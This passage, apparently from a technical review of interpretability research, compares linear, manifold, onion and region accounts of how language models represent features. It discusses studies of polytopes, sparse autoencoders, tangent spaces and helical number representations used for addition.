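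Neel Nanda, who led the Othello study, raised the main objection in the online discussion of the paper. Any ReLU network, even one with random weights, works by manipulating polytopes, so finding them doesn't show what a network has learned. Nanda took the real claim to be that polytopes are a more natural way to interpret a network. If so, polytopes have to explain networks better than directions do.

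Normalisation was also used to argue that training should favour directions. A transformer rescales the whole activation by a factor that depends on everything the activation contains. This preserves a feature that is a direction, but a feature that exists only at a certain distance from the origin could end up in the wrong region merely because an unrelated feature was also present.

Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, agreed that this seemed reasonable and replied that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can exist together. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling an activation vector never moves it across a boundary, so each polytope is in effect a set of directions. In the two-neuron example, the line $x=y$ passes through the origin, but $x+y=1$ does not. Sharkey thinks polytopes become relevant only for what a perfectly linear model can't explain.

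Nanda answered that the linear account describes the activations *between* non-linear steps and was never a claim that networks are perfectly linear. On this account, those activations consist of meaningful directions, and the non-linear steps turn old directions into new ones. A purely linear map could only mix the existing directions. Both sides therefore accept the non-linearity, but they disagree about whether one can describe its results without mentioning regions.

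Black and colleagues acknowledge that a polytope description, though complete, does not yet break a network into parts that people can understand separately, which is the largest drawback of their approach. Clustering puts each activation into exactly one group, which they compare to a dictionary with only one entry active at a time. Suppose a model distinguishes seven weekdays, 20 topics and two styles of capitalisation. The linear account needs 29 directions, whereas clustering needs 280 groups, one for each combination, and the list of groups does not show that 40 of them have Monday in common.

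In defence, they argue that each combination may interact with the neurons in its own way and so behave like a separate feature. They suggest recovering the parts by looking for directions among spline codes. In 2022 they were "not sure" whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

### Larger regions in language models

Polytopes are also technically awkward to apply to modern language models. Most of these models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes, and attention multiplies information from different tokens together. One way around this is to define regions by the model's output instead of by individual neurons.

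Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions in which small changes to an activation barely affect the output, while at the edges the output changes sharply. These stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes, and similar prompts tend to fall in the same one. The regions emerge during training and become clearer with more training or in larger models, which partly answers Nanda's objection. They would also fit the result of Gupta and colleagues, who saw the output change in steps when they steered between weekdays at an early layer.

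For the last layer, Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give an exact definition. The score of token $j$ is $w_j^\top h + b_j$, where $h$ is the final activation. Completing the square gives

$$\left\|h - \tfrac12 w_j\right\|^2 - \nu_j = \|h\|^2 - \left(w_j^\top h + b_j\right), \qquad \nu_j = b_j + \tfrac14\|w_j\|^2 .$$

The token with the highest score is therefore the one whose centre, $\tfrac12 w_j$, is nearest to $h$ after a correction of $\nu_j$. These corrected distances divide the space into convex cells, one per token, forming a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. The concept "Monday" is the cell where "Monday" is the most likely next token, and "weekday" is the union of seven cells.

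Ma and Wolfinger label a region at an earlier layer by running the rest of the network with the token attending only to itself and seeing which cell the token reaches. When other tokens contribute, their effect appears as a jump from one labelled region to another.

The definition is precise, but it shares the weakness Nanda saw in polytopes: every output layer of this kind has such cells, whether or not it has been trained. It also ties each concept to a next token, which works better for a concept like "Monday" than for one like sarcasm. Ma and Wolfinger tested whether the definition made categories easier for a linear probe to separate. On animals and plants in Phi-2, the probe's error was 11.1% with the region-based definition and 12.1% with Park et al.'s rescaled output vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the region-based definition did worse, with an error of 10.8% compared with 8.7%. It had the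 lowest error in three of four comparisons on these two models, but the margins were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Directions among local maps

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, combine the region account with the linear one. They think of the affine map in each region as a local expert and summarise it by one vector, its centroid:

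$$\mu(x) = J(x)^\top \mathbf{1} .$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a vector of ones, adds up the Jacobian's rows. In the two-neuron example, the regions 11, 10, 01 and 00 have the centroids $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$. Crossing a boundary changes the centroid by the weights of the neuron that switches on or off. The hypothesis is that features are linear directions among centroids, not among activations. Under this hypothesis, two inputs share a feature when the network processes them similarly.

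In a small demonstration, Walker and colleagues trained a network to tell the inside of a star from the outside. The centroids for points along the star's edges fell on straight lines. Centroids on one line imply parallel boundaries, so boundaries were stacked along each edge, much like the build-up of boundaries that Black and colleagues looked for between classes.

Their main experiment used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing, from not at all to perfectly. They trained networks to name the clothing and then trained linear probes to read the colour. A probe could read the colour from the activations just before the final classifier, even when colour was useless for the task. It could read the colour from the classifier's centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant.

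That is an advantage over an ordinary probe, which can pick up information that the network never uses. The experiment is more convincing when colour is random, because colour then largely disappears from the centroids while remaining in the activations. When colour matches clothing perfectly, a probe can read the colour from anything that reveals the type of clothing, even if the network ignores colour.

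Their comparisons on larger models are more mixed. Sparse autoencoders trained on centroids from the vision model DINOv2 produced features that classified new images better than features from autoencoders trained on activations. Walker and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate likely from unlikely text, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes trained on centroids again did better than those trained on activations. The researchers take this as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement, but the probe could equally be detecting plausibility, which often goes with truth.

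A centroid also omits some information about its region. It is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian, so a change that raises one output and lowers another by the same amount cancels out. It doesn't include the region's radius, a second parameter that helps determine where the region lies. Walker and colleagues leave the radii for later work.

### What the network does and where the data lie

Polytopes, stable regions and output cells all depend on what a network does with an activation. Other researchers use "region" for a cluster, a place where many activations lie. Replacing all the later layers of a network would change the polytopes at an earlier layer but leave the clusters there in place, while giving the original network a different kind of text would change the clusters but not the polytopes. A polytope may contain no activation that natural text produces, and one cluster may spread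 over many polytopes.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, map the places where activations lie with a mixture of factor analyzers. This is a statistical model in which each activation belongs mainly to one region and varies within it along a few directions:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$ (a plain average position, unlike Walker and colleagues' centroids), the ten columns of $W_k$ span a flat local subspace, $z$ gives the position within it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Because each region has its own subspace, many flat patches can approximate a curved manifold. Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

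Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others were broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. Within the genre region, separate local directions promoted words about fantasy, about television, and about detectives and spies. Larger concepts extended over several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

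Ma and Wolfinger object that such regions are only clusters without an exact geometry. That is true, but clusters can still be useful if interventions on them work. Shafran and colleagues tested such interventions on MIB, an interpretability benchmark that tests whether a method can find and swap one variable without disturbing the rest. The variables were facts about a place (its continent, language or country) and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table compares their method's scores, in per cent, with those of SAEs and a supervised search for a flat subspace.

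| Variable | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: regions | Gemma: supervised | Llama: SAE | Llama: regions | Llama: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions scored higher than the SAEs on every variable, and slightly higher than the supervised search on continents. When Shafran and colleagues used only the regions' centres in Gemma, the scores for facts about places barely changed, but the score for the answer position fell from 80% to 39%. It seems that an activation's region can be enough to identify a continent, while the position of an answer depends on variation within a region. These results are better evidence for regions than the themes of the clusters are, because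 the swaps changed the model's behaviour.

Their claim that the regions are easier to interpret is less secure. They report that interpretable parts made up 96% of a typical decomposition by regions, against 29% for SAEs. But a region model splits an activation into just two parts, a centre and an offset. The tests also differed. Annotators judged the offset by whether an activation's neighbours shared a theme, whereas a language model judged each SAE feature by whether its existing description fitted the text.

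### Sums of convex mixtures

A mixture of factor analyzers places an activation in one main region, so it has trouble with the 280 combinations of day, topic and capitalisation. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a geometry with regions that add. On their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, an activation is

$$x = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 .$$

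Each $i$ is a group of landmark points $a_{ij}$, called archetypes, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. Within a group, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the landmarks. These averages fill a convex polytope with landmarks at its corners. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, hence the name. In the paper's example, part of an image might combine "rabbit" from a group of animals, "brown" from a group of colours and "fluffy" from a group of textures.

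This resembles the manifold account's sum of curves, but the things being summed are solid, flat-sided shapes. Contributions still add, as in the linear account, but they can't be scaled without limit. A pure "rabbit" landmark is as rabbit-like as an activation can be, and moving further in that direction leaves the region. Fel and colleagues connect this with Peter Gärdenfors's model of human concepts as convex regions, in which anything between two members of a concept also belongs to it.

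Their main theoretical argument is based on attention. An attention head gives each token a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the head's output is a convex mixture (a weighted average) of vectors, one from each token. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a sum of convex mixtures. However, the vectors that a head averages change with every input, whereas the hypothesis requires a fixed set of landmarks. The MLP steps also add terms that are not convex mixtures.

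Fel and colleagues describe their evidence from DINOv2 as compatible with the hypothesis, not proof of it, but even that may be too favourable for one of the results. They found that a straight line between two activations soon leaves the places where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close. The path has to stay close because its corners are real activations. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two activations that use the same groups should stay inside that sum. The result fits the hypothesis only if the activations use different groups, or if real images fill the shapes unevenly.

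Fel and colleagues also found that ten landmarks per image could rebuild the image's activations with less error than an SAE. This is impressive given how tightly the weights are constrained, but the comparison favours the landmarks, which they fitted to each image separately, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. DINOv2's training may also encourage this geometry, since it compares images with a large set of learned prototypes. Most language models have no such step in their training.

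Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations at one layer generally don't determine the original groups. For instance, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so the hexagon alone doesn't show which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which record how the network formed the sum.

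## Where the accounts predict different observations

The four accounts overlap so much that several of them can often describe the same activations, just as the hexagon can be decomposed in two ways. A good fit therefore doesn't show which account is right. To choose between them, researchers need an operation, such as stretching an activation or averaging two activations, for which the accounts predict different results.

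### How far the accounts translate into one another

The weekday circle is easy to translate. A day at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1 is the point

$$\cos\theta\; c_1 + \sin\theta\; c_2 ,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. This is a weighted sum of two directions, as the linear account requires. It traces a circle instead of filling the plane only because the two weights depend on each other: their squares always add up to 1. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, make the same point about curved features in general, which can arise from linear features whose weights are heavily correlated. Translation the other way is easier still, because a ray is a very simple manifold.

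Inside a single polytope, the region account and the linear account agree. If $J$ is the matrix of the affine map that the network applies there, then

$$f(h + tv) = f(h) + t\,Jv$$

for as long as $h + tv$ stays inside. Adding $v$ has the same effect from every starting point in the polytope, which is what a supporter of the linear account expects of a meaningful direction. The two accounts can disagree only about steps that cross a boundary. Flat pieces can also follow a curve as closely as anyone likes. Twenty straight pieces, for example, stay within about 1% of a circle.

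### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

An SAE can only add up directions, but Bhalla and colleagues show that it can rebuild a curve in two ways. It can *span* the curve, using the same small group of dictionary entries for every point and varying their weights smoothly, or *tile* it, using different entries for different stretches. On the weekday circle, spanning would use the same few entries every day in different proportions, while tiling would use one entry for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on.

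One theorem gives a condition for spanning. Suppose the curve lies in a $k$-dimensional flat subspace, and some $k$ dictionary entries span that subspace. An ideal sparse decoder will use those $k$ entries if the cosine similarity between any two entries in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$ and the reconstruction error is small. For a circle, $k$ is 2 and the limit is one third. A trained SAE is not an ideal decoder, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens in practice.

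Bhalla and colleagues first made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, adding a few shapes together at a time in 128 dimensions. Their SAEs spanned the shapes best when about four entries were active at once. When many more were active, each shape was spread over a large, partly redundant set of entries, which they call dilution. They then trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These were diluted too. As they allowed more entries for a given manifold, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language version of the paper, gives the example of temperature, where one entry responds to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at the other.

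A dictionary of straight directions can also reconstruct a curve, so good reconstruction by an SAE doesn't favour the linear account. Dilution doesn't favour the manifold account either. On the curve of years, most of the SAEs had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues read this as tiling, but the last digit and the decade could also be two ordinary linear features that together specify a year.

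Which entries activate together is more informative. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which estimates a coupling for each pair of entries. The coupling is positive if the entries directly promote each other's activation and negative if they suppress it. Spanning should give positive couplings, strict tiling negative ones, and dilution a mixture. In a test with three entries each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings grouped the entries correctly, but similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not. Negative couplings alone don't show that a representation is curved. Seven unrelated directions for the seven days would have equally negative couplings, because a token can name only one day.

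### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true

Some apparent disagreements come from the coordinates researchers use to describe a network. If we replace every activation $h$ at some layer with $h' = Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a shift, and adjust everything that reads from that layer to compensate exactly, the outputs stay the same but much of the geometry changes. Park and colleagues give an example at the last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a claim of linearity is incomplete until researchers specify which of these changes would leave it true.

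The argument has a practical consequence for probes and steering vectors. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between activations, so it becomes $Av$. A probe reads a property by computing $w^\top h$, and to give the same readings after the change (up to a constant), its weights must become $(A^{-1})^\top w$. Suppose that $v$ and $w$ both equal $(1,1)$, and that $A$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Then

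$$v' = (2,\ 0.5), \qquad w' = (0.5,\ 2).$$

Adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading by 2 both before and after the change. But the steering and probe vectors, which were identical, are now 62 degrees apart.

A probe and a steering vector are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as a list of numbers. The paper proves that no general rule for converting one into the other holds under every invertible change of coordinates. To convert between them, researchers first have to choose how to measure angles, as Park and colleagues did with their causal inner product. Without such a choice, a probe's accuracy at reading sentiment is no evidence that adding its weights to an activation will change the sentiment, and a steering vector that works may still make a poor probe.

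Whether angles are meaningful also depends on where in the network researchers measure them. In ordinary attention, a head compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another by taking their inner product. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every comparison unchanged, so the angles among the keys can change while the network computes the same function. This particular change does not affect the residual stream, so it is not an objection to claims about angles there.

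The four accounts' claims depend to different degrees on the choice of coordinates. If the days of the week span a plane, they still span one after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Stretching can turn a circle of days into an ellipse, though the days still form a loop in calendar order. Modell and colleagues' claim that length along a curve is proportional to distance in meaning needs a fixed way of measuring length, up to an overall scale. Any linear change preserves an onion's ratio of scales, since $A(0.1v) = 0.1\,Av$, but shifting the origin can destroy it. An invertible linear change also preserves the number of polytope boundaries between two activations, but not their density, because density divides by distance.

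### Tests on which the accounts part

The table lists each account's predictions for five operations. The first three apply to the part of an activation that holds the feature in question, because a model with RMSNorm largely undoes rescaling of the whole activation before the next step.

| Test | Linear | Manifold | Onion | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the feature's part of the activation | More or less of the same thing | Leaves the curve, unless distance from the centre encodes intensity | A different value, such as another position | No change of meaning until it crosses into another region |
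| Take the midpoint of two values | A blend of the two, or the value between them if both lie on one line | The value between them, but only at the midpoint along the curve | The wrong scale | One value or the other, with a sharp switch between |
| Add two features | Contributions add | Contributions add between features, but not within one | Values that share a direction merge into one number | Effects add within a region and can jump at its edge |
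| Find the smallest subspace that carries the effect | One dimension for each feature | As many dimensions as the curve spans, so two for a circle | No separate subspace for values that share a direction | Different subspaces in different regions |
| Count boundaries per unit of distance | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | More between meanings than within one |

The midpoint test separates the accounts most clearly if the two values are far apart. Put the seven days at equal angles around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, which is $3 \times 360/7 \approx 154.3$ degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance of

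$$\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22$$

from the centre, while the midpoint along the arc, between Tuesday and Wednesday, lies at a distance of 1.

Both midpoints lie in the same direction from the centre and differ only in their distance from it. If the network uses only the angle, it should treat them alike. If it scores each day by an inner product with that day's vector, the days will rank in the same order at both midpoints, with Tuesday and Wednesday tied for first. But the differences between scores will be only 22% as large at the straight midpoint, so the output there should be much less certain. Sarfati and colleagues' straight path between two means had a similar effect.

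If the days are seven perpendicular directions, the midpoint of Monday and Thursday has a length of 0.71, is equally similar to both, and has no component along Tuesday or Wednesday. If the days are regions, the output should stay at one day for part of the way and then switch. The experiment is useful because it could have any of several distinct outcomes. Neighbouring days would be a poor choice because the midpoint of the straight line between them lies close to the arc.

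For an onion, the midpoint fails because it has the wrong scale. If three positions in a list have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the midpoint between the first and third has a scale of about 0.5, five times that of the second.

Scaling a feature works well for distinguishing an onion from the other geometries, but it is less useful for distinguishing a direction from a curve. If weekdays lie on a cone, as Engels and colleagues suggested, scaling the feature up means "more of the same day", just as it does on the linear account.

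### Adding features, and the smallest subspace

A recent experiment on addition shows how easily this kind of test can fail to test the intended hypothesis. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models an instruction, such as to say whether an animal can fly, followed by a query. They copied the activation at the end of the instruction into a run that contained only the query, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking of tokens. Copying two layers at once, such as layers 3 and 7, often raised the answer by more than the sum of the rises from copying each layer separately. The researchers could still separate the instructions with linear boundaries, and they conclude that the result casts doubt on how broadly the linear representation hypothesis applies.

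This result shows that researchers can underestimate a component by testing it alone, but it is weaker evidence about geometry. The linear account says that an activation is a sum. It doesn't say that the effects of changes at different layers add up after many steps of attention and MLPs. The main measure, one divided by the answer's rank, also exaggerates joint effects, because a rise from 100th place to 10th adds 0.09 and a rise from 10th to first adds 0.9. The same pattern appeared in the larger models' logits, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would add two features at one layer and look at the result before the next non-linear step.

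In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for numbers lie on a curve, yet swapping a single direction at layer 13 was enough to change the model's answer in many cases. The swap changed which position the model chose. When the model was comparing 3 with 10 and the activation for 3 was replaced with the one for 60, it answered "3", because it now treated the first number as the larger.

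At layer 14, one attention head copies the first number to the place where the model processes the second. According to Hindupur and colleagues, the relevant part of the activation is then

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ need not be straight-line functions. Swapping the two directions separately worked nearly as well as swapping the plane that they span. Part of this agreement is automatic. The directions are nearly perpendicular, and for perpendicular directions at one location the two operations are identical. The result is informative because the directions come from different places, one from the residual stream at layer 13 and the other from the output of the attention head, so the two numbers could have interacted on the way. It is also striking that this plane, two dimensions out of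 3,584, carried about as much of the effect as the full activation at the next layer.

The next step seems to fit the region account. Some neurons in the MLP of layer 14 respond only when the numbers fall within certain ranges, or compare them only within those ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons into a general one, and a single direction then encodes the answer. When the experimenters froze 12 neurons across the two layers, swapping the plane had much less effect. This one short calculation therefore involves a curve in the activations, a linear code that the model uses, and regions within which the model compares the numbers.

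The result of the subspace test also depends on the task. A network needs only the order of two numbers to decide which is larger, and a single direction preserves that order even if the numbers lie on a gentle curve. A calculation on a cycle, such as the months of the year, can't rely on one direction because December has to be next to January. So even if one dimension is enough for comparing numbers, other tasks that use numbers may need more.

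Boundary density is the only test in the table for which the other accounts make no prediction. A positive result, like the one Black and colleagues found in an image classifier, supports the region account but doesn't count against the rest. It would be more informative combined with the midpoint test. The region account predicts a cluster of boundaries at the switch if the output changes abruptly somewhere between Monday and Thursday, but no such cluster if the output changes gradually along the arc.

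### The tangent-space test

These tests all need a named feature, but Mackey and colleagues propose a test that doesn't. It is based on what happens when an activation moves slightly but stays among the activations that real inputs produce. The directions in which it can move this way form the tangent space at that point.

On the linear account, a feature can be a little stronger or weaker, so its own direction is one of these. On a circle around the origin, the only permitted movement is along the circle, at right angles to the line from the centre. Take an activation with one linear feature of strength 2 and one circular feature:

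$$h = (2,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

Changing the strength gives the tangent vector $(1,0,0)$, and moving round the circle gives $(0,-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$. Projecting $h$ onto the tangent space they span gives $(2,0,0)$ and leaves a remainder, called the normal part, of $(0,\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, so the projection separates the two features without using any information about what they are.

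Mackey and colleagues checked that this works in a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of which were non-zero. The network did the addition with two circles in a four-dimensional subspace of its 16-dimensional activation space, and kept the list in another eight dimensions. When they kept only the tangent part of the activation, the network reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance accuracy. When they kept only the normal part, it added perfectly but lost most of the list.

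They also trained an SAE with 28 entries on these activations. Of these, 22 tiled the surface formed by the two circles and six represented the list. An entry's normal share almost exactly predicted which group it belonged to ($R^2 = 0.9988$). So in this network, the tangent test could distinguish entries that tile a curve from those that represent linear features, which reconstruction error alone cannot do.

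Language models are harder because no one knows their true features. Mackey and colleagues estimated tangent spaces by making small variations in the input tokens and calculating how earlier layers transform them. They then applied the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranking of tokens, and checked the rank of a token that should be present, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. The table gives the median rank, averaged over six sets of tests, and lower is better.

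| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 461.8 | 137.0 | 9,609.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251.3 | 169.5 | 528.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 23.9 | 19.4 | 278.5 |

The tangent part did better than the normal part in all three models, as expected if most readable content is linear. Compared with the whole activation, the tangent part raised the share of cases with the right token in the top ten from 41% to 55% in Qwen, but lowered it from 51% to 42% in OLMo and from 60% to 57% in LLaMA.

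Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo, the normal part alone gave better results than the whole activation, and in LLaMA, removing either part made results worse. This fits the curved representations of numbers other researchers have found, but the method is least reliable for OLMo. In that model, a second estimate of the tangent space, made from neighbouring activations, agreed with the main estimate barely more than two random subspaces would agree with each other, and Mackey and colleagues suspect that the main estimate is poor.

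A more basic limit is that the test detects features whose strength can vary continuously, which is closer to Olah's definition of linearity than to the everyday meaning of "straight". It therefore doesn't quite separate straight features from curved ones. Suppose that "Monday" is always the same vector at the same strength. This is a good feature direction, but the test assigns it to the normal part because the activation can't move along it and stay among natural activations. A quantity that moves along a straight line some distance from the origin would also end up partly in the normal part, and a curve that isn't centred on the origin can end up partly in the tangent part.

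The small network avoided most of these problems because it had spare dimensions and its circles were nearly perfect. In the language models, the Jacobian lens also adds its own bias. It applies one fixed linear map to every activation, so it may miss information that the network reads non-linearly. The results are decent evidence that much of what a linear tool can read in these models is linear, but weaker evidence about content that such a tool can't read.

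### Is there a non-linear variable in a language model?

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. They knew of onion codes in small recurrent networks, and of an early study that reported a non-linear representation of the board in the Othello network before Nanda and colleagues found a linear one.

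The statement depends on a broad meaning of "linear". Geiger and colleagues call a variable linear if an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation, is enough to give it coordinates of its own. A circle in its own plane is linear in this sense, and also in Olah's. Lee and colleagues count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis, along with a spiral for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. For the circle, the disagreement is only about what "linear" means.

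On the generous meaning, most later work doesn't contradict the statement. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months and days with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, but the researchers could still swap the quantities involved through flat subspaces. Hindupur and colleagues needed only single directions for comparing numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model counts characters to decide where to break a line. Hindupur and colleagues cite it as a case in which a model does compute with a curved manifold, but a curve inside a small flat subspace is still linear in the relevant sense. The instruction representations in OLMo-2 don't refute the statement either, because the non-linearity was in how their effects combined.

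The most direct challenge is Kim's (2026) *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, which reports that a learned non-linear change of coordinates controlled a model's behaviour where a linear one, trained in the same way, largely failed. If the result holds up, it is the kind of example that is missing according to the statement. But a sufficiently flexible map can succeed for the wrong reason. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network. In its experiments, learned maps came close to perfect alignment even in networks with random weights, and they also worked on inputs outside their training data. Success on new inputs is therefore not enough to show that the network itself contains a non-linear variable.

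A convincing counterexample would need a variable that can be changed without disturbing other variables by using a simple non-linear map, chosen beforehand, but not by editing any flat subspace. The condition about other variables is essential because replacing the whole activation always transfers the variable. The same map should fail on a random network, and the search for flat subspaces should succeed on a comparable network known to have a linear code. The onion experiments met most of these conditions in small recurrent networks. In pretrained language models, researchers have mostly used linear maps to look for variables, and these maps could not have found a variable encoded non-linearly. The 2025 statement still looks correct, but the lack of known examples is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

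## What the network uses, as opposed to what can be seen in it

Two researchers can agree on the exact shape of a set of activations and still disagree about whether the network uses that shape in the calculation they are studying. Numbers are a good test case because models use them in several tasks with clear right answers. Researchers have traced in some detail how models add, count and compare numbers, and they have reached different conclusions about whether the models use curves to do it.

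### Visible, available and used

A pattern can be visible in the activations without being available to the rest of the network. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999 repeat at different intervals. Every model had peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10, and the frequencies of the numbers in the training text had the same peaks. They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tried to read each number's last digit from its vector with a linear probe. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer. On an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM had the larger peak at 10.

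A small example shows how this can happen. Write a number as $n = 10m + r$, where $r$ is its last digit, and place it on a line at

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm .$$

The term with $A$ produces a peak at 10 whatever $B$ is. If $B$ is small, the numbers ending in 3 lie close together and a probe can pick them out. If $B$ is large, they are scattered among the numbers ending in other digits, and a linear probe can do little better than chance.

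A network can also contain information it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require. It also distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does, using an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream regions, so its effect overstates what the silenced region contributes. In language models, removing an attention head can also understate its contribution, because later components can partly make up for the loss.

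The layer where a geometric pattern is clearest may not be the layer where the model uses it. Cacioli (2026) found in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that distances between representations of numbers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct follow a logarithmic scale, most clearly in late layers. Cacioli then pushed activations along a direction for size while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this had about four times the effect of a push in a random direction, but at layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the boundaries between numbers with different digit counts.

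This is suggestive, but the effect at layer 5 was under three percentage points. Cacioli also fitted the direction to only 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The late layers might also use size in a way that a push along one line can't reveal.

Several kinds of result together make a strong case that the network uses a shape. Moving an activation along the shape should change the output as the theory predicts. Removing the shape should damage the calculation it is thought to support more than it damages others. Ideally, researchers can also identify the attention heads or neurons that use it.

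### Addition on circles

The case for curves is strong in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top ,$$

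with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. The first entry is a straight line and each pair after it is a circle. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the activation at the first number with the point the formula gives for a different number, then measured how much this raised the score of the corresponding answer. At the best layer, the real activation for the other number raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to work with any arrangement. Removing the helix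 also damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

The straight part alone is too imprecise for reliable addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and used it to do the sums. Fewer than 20% were right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over the numbers 0 to 99, even that $R^2$ corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, and the errors of the two numbers combine. A circle with ten positions leaves far more room between neighbours. The researchers suggest that the circles work as a kind of error correction, though they call this evidence preliminary.

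In their account of GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Adding two angles requires products, as in

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

but they could not find the place where the network multiplies. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama, and they suspected that Llama works somewhat differently.

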